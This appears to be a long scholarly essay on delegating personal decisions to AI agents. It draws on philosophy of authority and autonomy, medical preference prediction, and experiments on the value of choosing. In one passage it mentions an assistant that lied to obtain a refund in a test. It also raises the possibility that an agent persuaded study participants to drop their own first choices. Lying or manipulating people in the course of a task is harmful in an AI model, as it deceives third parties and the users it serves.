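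Those formulas needed a person to choose the question and supply the data, but recent systems do much more of this themselves. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reported that the forecasting platform Metaculus had compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas the gap in spring 2025 had been 20 points. Most people deciding whether to defer to a bot are worse forecasters than those professionals, so premise 2 probably holds for them on many questions of this kind.

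Medicine offers evidence from real decisions. In the Swedish MASAI trial, whose results Hernström and colleagues published in 2025, about 106,000 women had breast screening. For half of them, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. For the others, an AI system scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The AI group also required 44% less reading work and had a similar rate of false alarms. The AI system decided how many radiologists read each scan, but radiologists still decided which women to call back.

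So premise 2 has good support for questions whose answers somebody can eventually check. The evidence is much thinner for decisions whose quality depends on what a particular person cares about, such as whether Ruth should have had dinner with Owen.

### Giving up one's own judgement

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff would have rejected the argument however well machines performed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains, Wolff held that every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on their own assessment of right and wrong every time they act. A person who does something because somebody told them to breaks this duty, even if the order was good and they had agreed beforehand to obey.

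Wolff was writing about moral judgement, so his argument has little bearing on choosing dishwasher tablets. It matters more when an agent's decisions can wrong other people. If Ruth's agent lied to get her a refund, as one assistant did in the Vals AI test, the fact that it usually makes good decisions would be a poor excuse.

John Stuart Mill raised a different objection, this time to premise 2, in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can, so outsiders who interfere are likely to get things wrong. The objection was stronger in 1859, when no outsider could read all of a person's letters and bank statements in a minute. An agent may now have better information about Ruth's circumstances than she does, including the date her insurance runs out, but much of what she feels never reaches her email.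 Mill also argued that people develop their judgement only by using it, which raises the worry that long delegation could weaken a person's abilities.

Raz replies to Wolff that deferring can itself be an exercise of judgement. He agrees that reason never justifies giving up the right and duty to act on one's own judgement, all things considered. But the things to consider include second-order reasons, such as the fact that somebody else is more reliable. If Ruth looks at the evidence and concludes that her agent is better at spotting billing errors, she acts on her own judgement when she leaves the bills to it. Raz calls it a misconception that autonomy means deciding every issue on its merits.

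This seems right, but it doesn't remove the loss of autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if Raz's theory succeeds, one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Ruth uses her judgement once, to decide whom to trust, and then gives it up on each bill. That may be worthwhile for bills, but it becomes less so as a single judgement covers more decisions. Trusting an agent with "my social life" would replace hundreds of judgements about particular friends.

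### Knowing that the machine is better

Raz's reply assumes that Ruth has some basis for trusting the machine. If the machine decides better than she does but she cannot tell, following it would improve her decisions only by luck.

Raz seems to address this in *The Problem of Authority*, where he writes that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects". People needn't have investigated, but an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would have to show them that the authority is legitimate. Kirby finds this requirement hard to square with other parts of Raz's work. If people must have a reliable belief that an authority meets the conditions, then following it preserves their self-reliance, as Raz wants. But Raz also defends governments that promote a true view of the good life among citizens who may not share it, and Kirby argues that this defence works only without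 the belief requirement.

There is a strong case for keeping the requirement for machines. Without it, an agent that took the wine out of Ruth's basket while she protested might have a legitimate claim to decide, if it was right about her health. The argument would then support imposing good decisions on people, which is different from letting them delegate.

Ruth could meet the requirement by answering some questions herself, alongside the machine, and seeing who does better. Only the questions on which they disagree would help her compare the two. With the figures above, she would need about 43 disagreements to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the machine's advantage at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. Getting that many would take about 120 decisions, and she would have to find out the right answer to every disagreement. This might take a couple of years for billing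 errors. For home insurance, which she chooses once a year, it would take over a century, and the company behind the agent would have changed the software many times by then.

In practice, she would rely on other people's tests, as she does with doctors and car brakes. That is reasonable when the standard is shared, such as whether a bill adds up. The tests help less when the standard is her own, because an agent that suits most customers may still rank insurers in a way she would hate. Placani adds that it can be vague whether a person is acting better on their reasons, and in those cases even a perfect record of past decisions wouldn't settle who had done better.

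Placani also separates believing that an authority is legitimate from acting as if it were. On this view, Raz's conditions give people reason only to go along with an authority, because doing so will probably help. This is a problem for a theory of legitimate authority, but it matters less for Ruth. She can reasonably try an agent on her bills for six months without believing that it is better, provided that mistakes would do little harm and she can stop. She has much less reason to gamble on a choice she can't reverse.

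Quigley considers a harder case, in which a person has good evidence that an authority is better overall and also good evidence that it is wrong this time. During a pandemic, a government divides its territory into districts and reasonably bans travel between them. A woman lives just inside one district, and a relative she loves is suffering without proper care a few streets away in another. She accepts that the government knows more than she does about infectious disease. But she knows about her relative, whom the officials didn't know about when they drew the boundary. Quigley calls this kind of knowledge accidental expertise.

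Under the pre-emption thesis she should obey, because her case falls within the range where the government generally does better. This is hard to accept, but if she must ask each time whether she knows something special, she is back to weighing every order on its merits, which pre-emption was meant to spare her. Quigley therefore proposes replacing pre-emption with a habit of obedience. People would follow the law automatically, as an experienced driver changes gear, until something unusual prompted them to stop and think. The habit would sometimes lead them wrong, but it would save them time and help them avoid some of their own biases.

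This fits the arithmetic well. The eight cases where Ruth had spoken to the plumber were cases of accidental expertise, and her total improved because she deferred everywhere else. It also suggests that premise 4 should justify a strong habit of deferring, not complete deference. But that habit only works if the person sees enough to notice the unusual case. If the agent buys the goods or sends the email before Ruth hears about it, she can't notice in time to intervene. The evidence on vetoes bears on whether people who do see the machine's decision override it in the right cases.

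### Better judgement and the right to direct

Being better at a decision doesn't give anybody the standing to make it for someone else. Suppose a retired dietitian moves in next door to Ruth. She would plan Ruth's meals better than Ruth does, and Ruth knows this and doesn't much mind who plans them. Raz's conditions all seem to be met, yet the neighbour has no right to tell Ruth what to eat, and Ruth does nothing wrong if she ignores her.

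The same objection applies to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons in which one country annexes part of another against the inhabitants' will and then governs them well. Most people feel the annexation is still unjustified. Simmons concludes that good government isn't enough without consent. Defenders of the annexing state's right to rule can reply that real annexations nearly always involve violence and injustice, which may distort our reaction to the imaginary one.

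Raz has a partial reply. He calls his thesis the *normal* justification of authority, and Placani notes that Raz doesn't think his two conditions are always sufficient, because other moral considerations may count. But consent plays only a small part in his theory. According to Kirby, Raz allows it to make an authority legitimate when the authority falls just short of meeting the conditions.

The objection does little to weaken the argument for voluntary delegation. If Ruth asks the dietitian to plan her meals, the dietitian no longer needs an independent right to do so, and Ruth can still overrule the plan on any given day. If she delegates to a machine instead, the argument justifies her choice to defer without requiring that the machine have a right to her deference.

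It matters a great deal whether the person who delegates a decision is also the person it affects. If Ruth's agent chooses clinics better than her mother does, that may justify her mother in using it, but it doesn't entitle Ruth to use it for her mother without asking. The same applies to a bank and its loan applicants, though that case is also covered by law.

### Good decisions that nobody authorised

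A group may also lose autonomy by accepting good decisions. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) begins with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected politicians with panels of about 300 citizens chosen by lot. Each panel would make the law on one subject, such as farming or tax. Guerrero argues that powerful interests would find the panels harder to buy than politicians, and that the laws would be better and closer to what the public wants. Slater points out that if all that matters is having better laws that are closer to what the public wants, an AI system might do even better.

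He imagines one called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. It draws on data about the whole population and proposes policies that everyone agrees are far better than the politicians' own. The politicians start adopting its proposals. When one politician ignores its advice and things go badly, the angry public votes in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. From then on, it makes all policy and keeps adjusting to what people want.

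By stipulation, Landru's policies are good and match public values. Slater thinks they still lack authorisation. He compares the situation to that of an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking her. The employer can fairly feel wronged, even if she would have placed the same order the next day. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, she wouldn't be wronged, but Slater suspects she might still feel that her involvement lacked something. He links this to the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that autonomous people decide what is valuable and are themselves responsible for the shape of their lives.

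Although the public authorised Landru in a referendum, Slater argues that one vote can't supply autonomy for good, because autonomy is mainly a feature of a long stretch of life. A vote every fifty years on whether to keep the system wouldn't be enough either. The public must have a regular say and know something about the policies and the reasons for them, because people can't take responsibility for decisions they know nothing about. If nobody could explain why Landru chose one policy over another, voters couldn't properly authorise it. Slater doesn't require every citizen to follow the explanation, as long as some can follow it and explain it to the rest.

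Slater admits that his conditions are hard to make precise. Voters today often know very little about the laws their representatives pass, yet he counts electing representatives as a form of authorisation. If that is enough, the standard for being informed must be fairly low, and a Landru that faced elections every four years and published its reasons might well meet it. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority, which is a reason to keep some such requirement. Two equally wise laws can differ in whether the people who live under them had any part in making them.

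Slater's argument also relies on the idea, which he acknowledges is controversial, that a nation can be autonomous in roughly the way a person can. But his conditions also make sense for one person. If Ruth reviewed everything she had delegated each year, and the agent gave her the reasons for its main decisions, she would largely meet them. She could then have most of the benefit of those decisions and still be their author in Slater's sense. On that reading, he adds a condition to the argument from better decisions without defeating it.

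### Choices with no best option

The philosopher Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that some of the most important choices in life have no best option, and that more information wouldn't reveal one. If so, the assumption made so far, that some decisions are better than others and that a machine might find them, doesn't always hold.

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates the idea with someone choosing between life as a musician and life as an accountant. Accounting offers more security and music more artistic pleasure. After a lot of thought, the person finds neither career better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one should make it better than the other. But if the accountant's salary rose by $500 a year, the person might still not find accounting better than music, even though the new accounting job is better than the old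 one. The two original careers were therefore not equally good.

Chang calls this the small improvement argument. She concludes that besides "better", "worse" and "equally good" there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". Two options are on a par if they are similar in overall value but offer very different kinds of value. They can still be compared, since either would be better than a sufficiently bad option of the other kind.

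When options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies don't settle which to choose. Chang thinks that people can then create new reasons by committing themselves. Someone who puts their will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy gives themselves a new reason to be a philosopher, and they may now have most reason to choose that career. People can also drift, by taking an option without committing to anything. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng's summary of a talk Chang gave in February 2025, gives the example of drifting into a relationship with Harry. He remains on a par with Tom and Dick, whereas a commitment would make him the best person to spend one's life with.

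This is a serious problem for premise 2. A machine can't act better on Ruth's reasons if those reasons don't favour either option. It might predict very accurately which option she would commit to, but Chang replies that the reason doesn't exist until she commits. Kozlovski compares people making ordinary choices to detectives looking for the answer, and people making hard choices to authors. He thinks handing hard choices to a machine would turn people into its "marionettes". That is an exaggeration if someone delegates only one or two of these choices, though less so if they delegate them all.

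One objection to Chang is that there is always a best option, and choices are hard only because nobody can tell which it is. Wang (2025) rejects this view in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* but notes that a minority of philosophers hold it. If they are right, a sufficiently good machine could find the answer to Ruth's hard choices, and premise 2 would withstand Chang's objection. Chang replies that some hard choices concern things on which the person choosing is the authority. Someone tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie can have all the information there is about which tastes better to them and still find neither better, even after a dollop of cream improves the pie. This is convincing for desserts, but it's less clear that careers work the same way, since nobody can fully experience both.

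#### Handing hard choices back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that technology will go on making choices for people, not only advising them, and proposes that it should recognise hard choices and ask for human input on them. Programmers already allow for uncertainty, she says, but a merely uncertain machine may pick at random, whereas in a hard choice nothing about the options themselves ever makes a random pick permissible. She told Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that this fix is necessary if machines are to align with human values.

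Her team at Oxford has been building early versions. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that would apply an employer's criteria and flag a hard choice between candidates, so that the hiring committee could decide what it most valued. The committee's answer would then shape how the system handled later cases. The team is also prototyping an app, based on a language model, that would help people identify a hard choice of their own, work through the values involved and commit to one option. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can't yet show whether the approach would work in a real hiring department or for someone like Ruth.

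Wang agrees that machines should sometimes detect hard choices but thinks Chang has said too little about how. Many automated systems give each aim a weight and add up the scores. One option's total is always higher than, lower than or equal to another's, so these systems can't represent a fourth relation. Other systems list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. This doesn't isolate hard choices either, because the list can include options that any sensible person would rank easily. A language model can label a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as a prediction of what people would say and doubts that anyone could collect good enough data to make such predictions reliable. Chang's planned app depends on a more hopeful view.

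Wang suggests running several scoring systems at once, each with slightly different but acceptable weights. If the same option scores highest in all of them, the machine can choose it. If different options come first, the choice is hard. Suppose that in her search for a care home, Ruth cares about closeness and quality of care. One home scores 9 out of 10 for closeness and 6 for care, and another scores 5 and 9. If the two aims have equal weight, the nearer home wins by 7.5 to 7. If closeness counts for 40%, the other wins by 7.4 to 7.2. Raising the second home's care score from 9 to 9.1 doesn't remove the conflict, so the method passes the small improvement test. A third home that scored 4 and 5 would lose under any weights, and the agent could drop it without asking her.

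This is a promising division of work, because the machine removes the options that are clearly worse and the person makes the commitment. But somebody has to decide which weights are acceptable. If the company behind the agent sets a narrow range, the scoring systems will nearly always agree and Ruth will rarely hear about a hard choice, while a wide range will mean she gets questions all day.

Handing every hard choice back to people would also be impractical. Wang points out that a self-driving car may have to trade one person's risk against another's many times on one journey, and that returning each choice to the driver would be dangerous and pointless. People could instead settle the policy in advance, and Wang describes a study of liver transplants in this way. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions, eliminated those that were worse in every respect,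 and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once they had chosen a rule, a computer could rank the patients for each organ as it arrived.

Some hard choices don't deserve anyone's attention. Wang can't decide between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily. Chang's ban on coin flips looks too strict for such choices, although she limits it to reasons found in the options themselves and accepts that saving time can be a good reason to flip. Ruth would do well to let her agent pick between two equally appealing restaurants, but to insist that it consult her about the care home.

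## Whether choosing has value beyond the result

Suppose Ruth's agent plans exactly the weekend she would have planned, with the same walk, film and friends to lunch. The results are identical, so if she has lost anything by not choosing, choosing must have value beyond the result.

In *The Significance of Choice*, T. M. Scanlon (1988) gives several reasons why people value choosing. People often want to choose because they are the best judges of what they will enjoy, as with a menu. A machine that always picked the dish the person would have picked would remove that reason. But a choice can also express something about the person who makes it. Scanlon, for example, wants to choose an anniversary present himself. If Ruth's agent buys her mother the scarf Ruth would have bought, the scarf no longer shows that Ruth thought about what her mother would like. Being allowed to choose can also show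 that other people consider someone competent. An adult whose family picked her clothes might feel insulted even if she liked them.

Even when a machine predicts a person's choice perfectly, making the choice themselves still matters because it expresses something about them and respects their standing to decide. These reasons matter far more for presents than for dishwasher tablets, which fits Raz's view that deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well on some matters but not others.

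### Patients who can no longer choose

This problem arises in real medical care. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stops at home. She survives, but lack of oxygen badly damages her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and fed through a tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

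In many countries, relatives who decide for a patient are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that her treatment should follow the answer. A prediction can help only with working out what she would have decided.

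In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate how likely a patient who had lost the capacity to decide was to want a treatment. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various imagined situations, and record details such as their age, education and religion. The model would learn which details go with which wishes. A doctor would then enter the patient's details and condition, and her relatives and doctors could take the resulting estimate into account.

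Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, later proposed a personalised version. It would further train an existing language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers. Developers could give medical material more influence by repeating it more often during training. The system would predict which treatment S would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have. The group hadn't finished a detailed prototype by April 2026, when it answered its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

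### How well relatives predict

The case for a predictor depends partly on how often relatives are wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined scenarios and their surrogates, usually relatives, tried to guess the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't help.

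Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

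Relatives also tend to be overconfident. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 partnered Swiss adults aged 50 or over. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather or very well, but 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation.

The first predictor built with machine learning used data from the same Swiss survey. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) trained three versions on data from 1,811 people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation. The best version was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

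These percentages mean little without knowing how often a person would be right by always guessing the more common answer:

| Decision | Who predicted | Correct | Always guessing the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Surrogates | 96% | 97.5% |
| Life-prolonging treatment when recovery of capacity is unlikely | Partners | 81.3% | 94.6% |
| Resuscitation | Best machine-learning model | 70.6% | About 63% |

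The stroke figures come from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, which compared the answers of 200 patients and their surrogates. Only five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. The partners' figure is from Meier and colleagues, who let people answer that they had no idea, so only 8.4% were actually wrong. The 63% for resuscitation is the share of Meier's smaller sample who wanted it. If the larger sample was similar, the model had learned a little about how individuals differ.

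A patient with unusual wishes has the most to lose from a bad guess. A rule based on the majority will always misjudge her wishes, and the stroke results suggest that relatives often will too. A personalised predictor would be most valuable if it could recognise such patients, so its overall accuracy is a poor measure of its value.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Suppose a model correctly predicts that S would want the feeding to stop. One view is that following the prediction respects her autonomy, because she gets the treatment she would have chosen. The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that a decision made for S should rest on reasons she would have recognised. If the prediction is based on evidence that most women of her age and education would refuse, the decision rests on a fact that S would probably never have treated as a reason. On their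 view, the decision satisfies her preference without respecting her as someone who had reasons for it.

The personalised version partly answers this objection because its evidence would come from S's own life. Earp and colleagues imagine a system that cites an old email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family could read the email and judge for themselves how much it should count.

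Critics reply that a machine can't appreciate the man's reasons. Earp and colleagues think this holds machines to a higher standard than relatives. If a daughter correctly reports what her father told her he wanted, few people would complain that she doesn't fully understand why he wanted it. This is a good answer to the claim that whoever speaks for a patient must understand their reasons. But the father had made a decision and told his daughter, whereas a predictor infers a decision that the patient may never have made. A fairer comparison is with a daughter who has to guess what her father would want, and unless he appointed her, she has no more authority from him than the machine does.

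*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, suggests that people disagree here because they mean different things by autonomy. If they mean what Enoch calls sovereignty, prediction does nothing for it, because the patient doesn't weigh the options or decide. The survey's discussion notes that a relative's guess doesn't give the patient sovereignty either. If they mean what Enoch calls non-alienation, where treatment fits the patient's own preferences, a more accurate prediction serves it.

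The philosopher Jakob Mainz raises a different objection, that patients can also have preferences about *how* others work out what they want. S might hate the idea of software reading her social media posts, even if it reached the right answer. Earp and colleagues reply that people could choose in advance whether to have a predictor and which data it may use. That would give S a real choice, although she would have to make it before she fell ill, and many people never write down their wishes. Critics of the personalised predictor have also suggested that it could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, for her to correct and approve. This seems the best use of it, because S would make the decision herself.

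*Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) found no single goal that a clear majority of patients put first, and recommended that doctors also record how patients want decisions to be made. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A major theme in the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made.

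The case for relying on a machine's prediction is unusually strong for S, because she can't decide anything now and a correct prediction of her wishes doesn't take a decision away from her. Ruth can still decide, and her agent could ask her in a few seconds, so accuracy alone is a much weaker reason for the agent to go ahead without her.

### Training an agent to speak for oneself

People who are still well can say whether they would want a machine to speak for them later. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) held four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had personal or family experience of serious illness. Each participant described their values and how they would trade off a longer life, pain and cost. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing.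 In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, before seeing what an agent built on the language model GPT-4o recommended for them. Their comments went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading its reasons. The agent had therefore matched their original decision in 56 cases, about 75%. The nine reversals may have been second thoughts of the kind a good doctor could prompt, or the agent may have talked people out of what they wanted. The study does not show which, and this uncertainty is a serious problem for any test that shows people a prediction before asking them whether it was right.

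Participants were happy for the agent to help them think. One said she didn't know how to speak for herself, but the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. Several wanted it to record their wishes while their minds were clear and defend those wishes later. A man whose mother had wanted a quiet death recalled panicking and telling the doctor the wrong thing. One woman would have trusted the agent over her doctor, who she believed was legally required to attempt resuscitation. She also thought the agent would sometimes be better than relatives who wanted her to live no matter what.

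Participants were more reluctant to let the agent make the decision. One man agreed with it in four of the five scenarios but still said that a choice about life support was so painful that "the bot cannot make it". Another participant trusted the agent because she had trained it, but wanted a person to witness the process. Others thought families would expect the doctor to consult them even if the patient had recorded her wishes. People also disliked having to give a plain yes or no, and one worried about an agent that kept learning as she aged, since a legal document at least stays the same.

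The study was small and used imagined decisions, so it doesn't establish how common these views are. It does show that someone can accept a machine's answer and still refuse to let the machine give it. The man who objected in the life support case didn't claim that the agent had misunderstood him.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure this reluctance by seeing how much people give up to stay in control. But people may also keep a decision because they expect to do better themselves, dislike risk or distrust the other party.

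For *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz designed an experiment to exclude these motives. They paired human participants, one as the "principal" and the other as the "agent". Each pair had a project with two possible forms, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. Whoever controlled the project chose its form and how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The principal started with control. She stated how much effort she would put in if she kept it, and the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand it over. At that minimum, keeping control and delegating it should have been equally attractive to her.

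Each of the principal's two options was a lottery, with a known chance of success and known payments to both people. In the second part of the experiment, she put a cash value on each lottery with no decision attached. If she cared only about the payments, the two values should have been equal. On average, participants valued the lottery from delegating about 17% more than the one from keeping control. Someone who valued the control lottery at £10 would have wanted a lottery worth roughly £11.70 before giving up control. Attitudes to risk can't easily explain the difference, because the same person valued both lotteries, and concern for the partner can't easily explain it either, because the lotteries also paid the partner.

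David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) used a simpler task in *The Control Premium*. Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Overconfident people would bet on themselves too often, so the researchers separately asked participants how likely they thought they and their partner were to be right. Given those beliefs, people who wanted only to make the most money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but participants did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control. This estimate depends on participants having reported their beliefs accurately, since anyone who privately rated themselves higher than they admitted would seem to be paying for control.

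Neither experiment involved a machine, and that may matter. In *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2017), Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel found that people valued a decision right more because they wanted to keep others from interfering than because they wanted freedom or power. Software might not feel like interference of this kind. Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer in which people facing possible losses were more willing to delegate to AI, because they saw it as having no interests of its own and as easier to control than a person. If Ruth thought of her agent as a tool, she might pay nothing to keep a decision from it, but she might feel differently once she remembered that a company was behind it.

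The quiz experiment also measured a preference for relying on one's own performance, which isn't quite the same as a preference for choosing. Ruth may be glad that her own answer wins the money but not want to choose between insurers.

### Slight control

People seem to need only a little control to accept a machine's judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast students' scores on a standardised test and paid bonuses for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points.

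A second experiment varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. Around 70% chose it when they could adjust them, whether the limit was ten, five or two points. An adjustment of two points can barely correct a bad forecast, so people's belief that they could improve the results is unlikely to explain the whole effect. They appear to have wanted some say over the result, but cared little how much.

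Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test and mostly confirmed its result. Letting people choose the algorithm that produced the model also made them more willing to use it, but letting them choose the model's inputs didn't. Both papers tested forecasts from statistical models, which are very different from an agent that sends email and spends money.

This is good news for anyone who wants people to use accurate forecasts, but it is less reassuring about autonomy. People who can move a forecast by only two points have hardly any power over it, yet that was enough to persuade many of them to use it. Similarly, if the company behind Ruth's agent chose her order but let her swap one brand of pasta for another, she might feel in charge of the shopping without having much say in it.

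### What people say they would keep

Surveys cover decisions that experimenters can't easily bring into a laboratory. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each respondent considered nine tasks from a list of 45, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15% of cases, "none" in 16%, and something in between in the rest.

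On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the amount people wanted to hand over averaged 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, compared with 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Communication also had the largest share of people who wanted to hand over everything, at 25.3%. Small decisions about whom to answer and when can shape a friendship, so people may not naturally keep the choices most important to their relationships.

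Wheeler and colleagues also asked how worried people were that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Those who worried more wanted slightly less automation, after adjusting for the other factors in the survey. One extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.08 points less automation, whereas one extra point of trust in the AI was associated with wanting 0.47 points more. Much of the reluctance to automate may therefore concern the result.

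In their comments, many people described dividing the task with the agent. One wanted the agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. People explicitly reserved a review, a veto or the final decision in only 8.8% of the usable comments, though nobody had asked them about these directly.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, found that 448 software developers at Microsoft set firmer limits on AI. The developers wrote about where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and three language models sorted 1,535 responses by how much independence the developer would allow the AI at most. In 74% of responses, the developer required their own approval before the AI's work took effect, wanted AI only to advise, or didn't want it involved at all. In another 10%, the developer would let the AI's work go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in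 16%, they would let AI act with little or no human involvement.

The reasons varied with the kind of control at stake. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Those who identified with a task and enjoyed it were less willing to let AI decide without their sign-off. One developer didn't want to hand over a design and get back finished code "because I enjoy coding". That reason would hold even if the code were perfect, so this developer clearly valued the activity as well as its product. Developers were more willing to give up the decision when a task was mentally demanding.

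These links were also small, and the sample is selective. Of the 8,000 developers invited, 1,193 responded, and the researchers dropped 412 of them for writing too little to classify. People with strong feelings about AI may well have written more. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that Microsoft's enthusiasm for AI would, if anything, make its developers less protective of their work than developers elsewhere.

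### From a wish to a moral value

People can value a choice because they wrongly believe it improves their chances. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When Langer's team later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Some may simply have liked having chosen their ticket, but if they thought it was luckier, the higher price reflects that mistake and not the value of choosing. Bartling and colleagues' design guards against this mistake much better because participants knew the chances of success.

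Even if people's wish to choose involves no mistake, it doesn't prove that choosing has moral value. People also pay for fashionable shoes, so anyone who argues for protecting choice must explain why the wish to choose deserves more weight. One reason, from Scanlon, is that denying people a choice can imply that they aren't competent to make it. Denying them a choice can imply this even if they would happily let others choose, so a survey finding no wish to choose wouldn't show that people lose nothing when others choose for them.

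The wish to choose may also change as people get used to delegating. Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, and developers with more AI experience allowed it more independence. Both studies measured people at only one point in time, so perhaps people who like delegating use AI more. But if experience does weaken the wish to choose, a value that depended entirely on that wish would weaken too, at the time when people were handing over the most decisions. If sovereignty matters because each person has one life to run, it would remain as important as before.

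The evidence has some bearing on how an agent should treat a particular person. If Ruth likes planning her weekends, an agent that plans the identical weekend for her deprives her of an enjoyable hour, whatever philosophers conclude about autonomy. It doesn't if she finds planning a chore and says so. The agent would have to ask her, because an average premium of 17% can't show whether she enjoys planning.

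## Freeing attention for the choices that matter

Ruth may enjoy planning her weekends, but she gets nothing out of comparing bin bags. If her agent made that choice and a hundred like it, she would have more time to think about her mother's care or whether to change jobs. She would make fewer decisions but might have more control over her life. This argument for delegation, unlike the argument from better decisions, can hold even if the agent decides slightly worse than she would.

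This argument for delegating small choices to machines depends on three assumptions: small choices use up attention people could spend elsewhere, people do spend some of that attention on important choices, and those choices go better as a result. Researchers have studied the first assumption extensively and the other two much less.

### Deciding how to decide

People often decide how they will choose before a choice comes up. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) called this a second-order decision. Ruth makes one when she resolves never to buy an extended warranty, and another when she tells her agent to handle the groceries.

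In a later version of *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) compares these strategies by when the thinking happens. A rule such as Ruth's takes thought beforehand but hardly any in the shop. Tossing a coin takes little thought at either point. Delegating usually takes little thought beforehand, but someone else then has to do the thinking. A few people deliberate at length both before and during a decision, which Sunstein considers reasonable for choices such as whether to leave a marriage or start a war.

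Sunstein proposes choosing the strategy with the lowest sum of decision costs and error costs. Decision costs include time, stress, boredom and guilt. Error costs depend on the number, size and kind of mistakes a strategy produces. If careful thought had no decision costs, people would generally do best to consider every case on its merits. Because it does have them, a delegate who makes some mistakes can be the better choice. Sunstein warns that no single scale measures all these costs.

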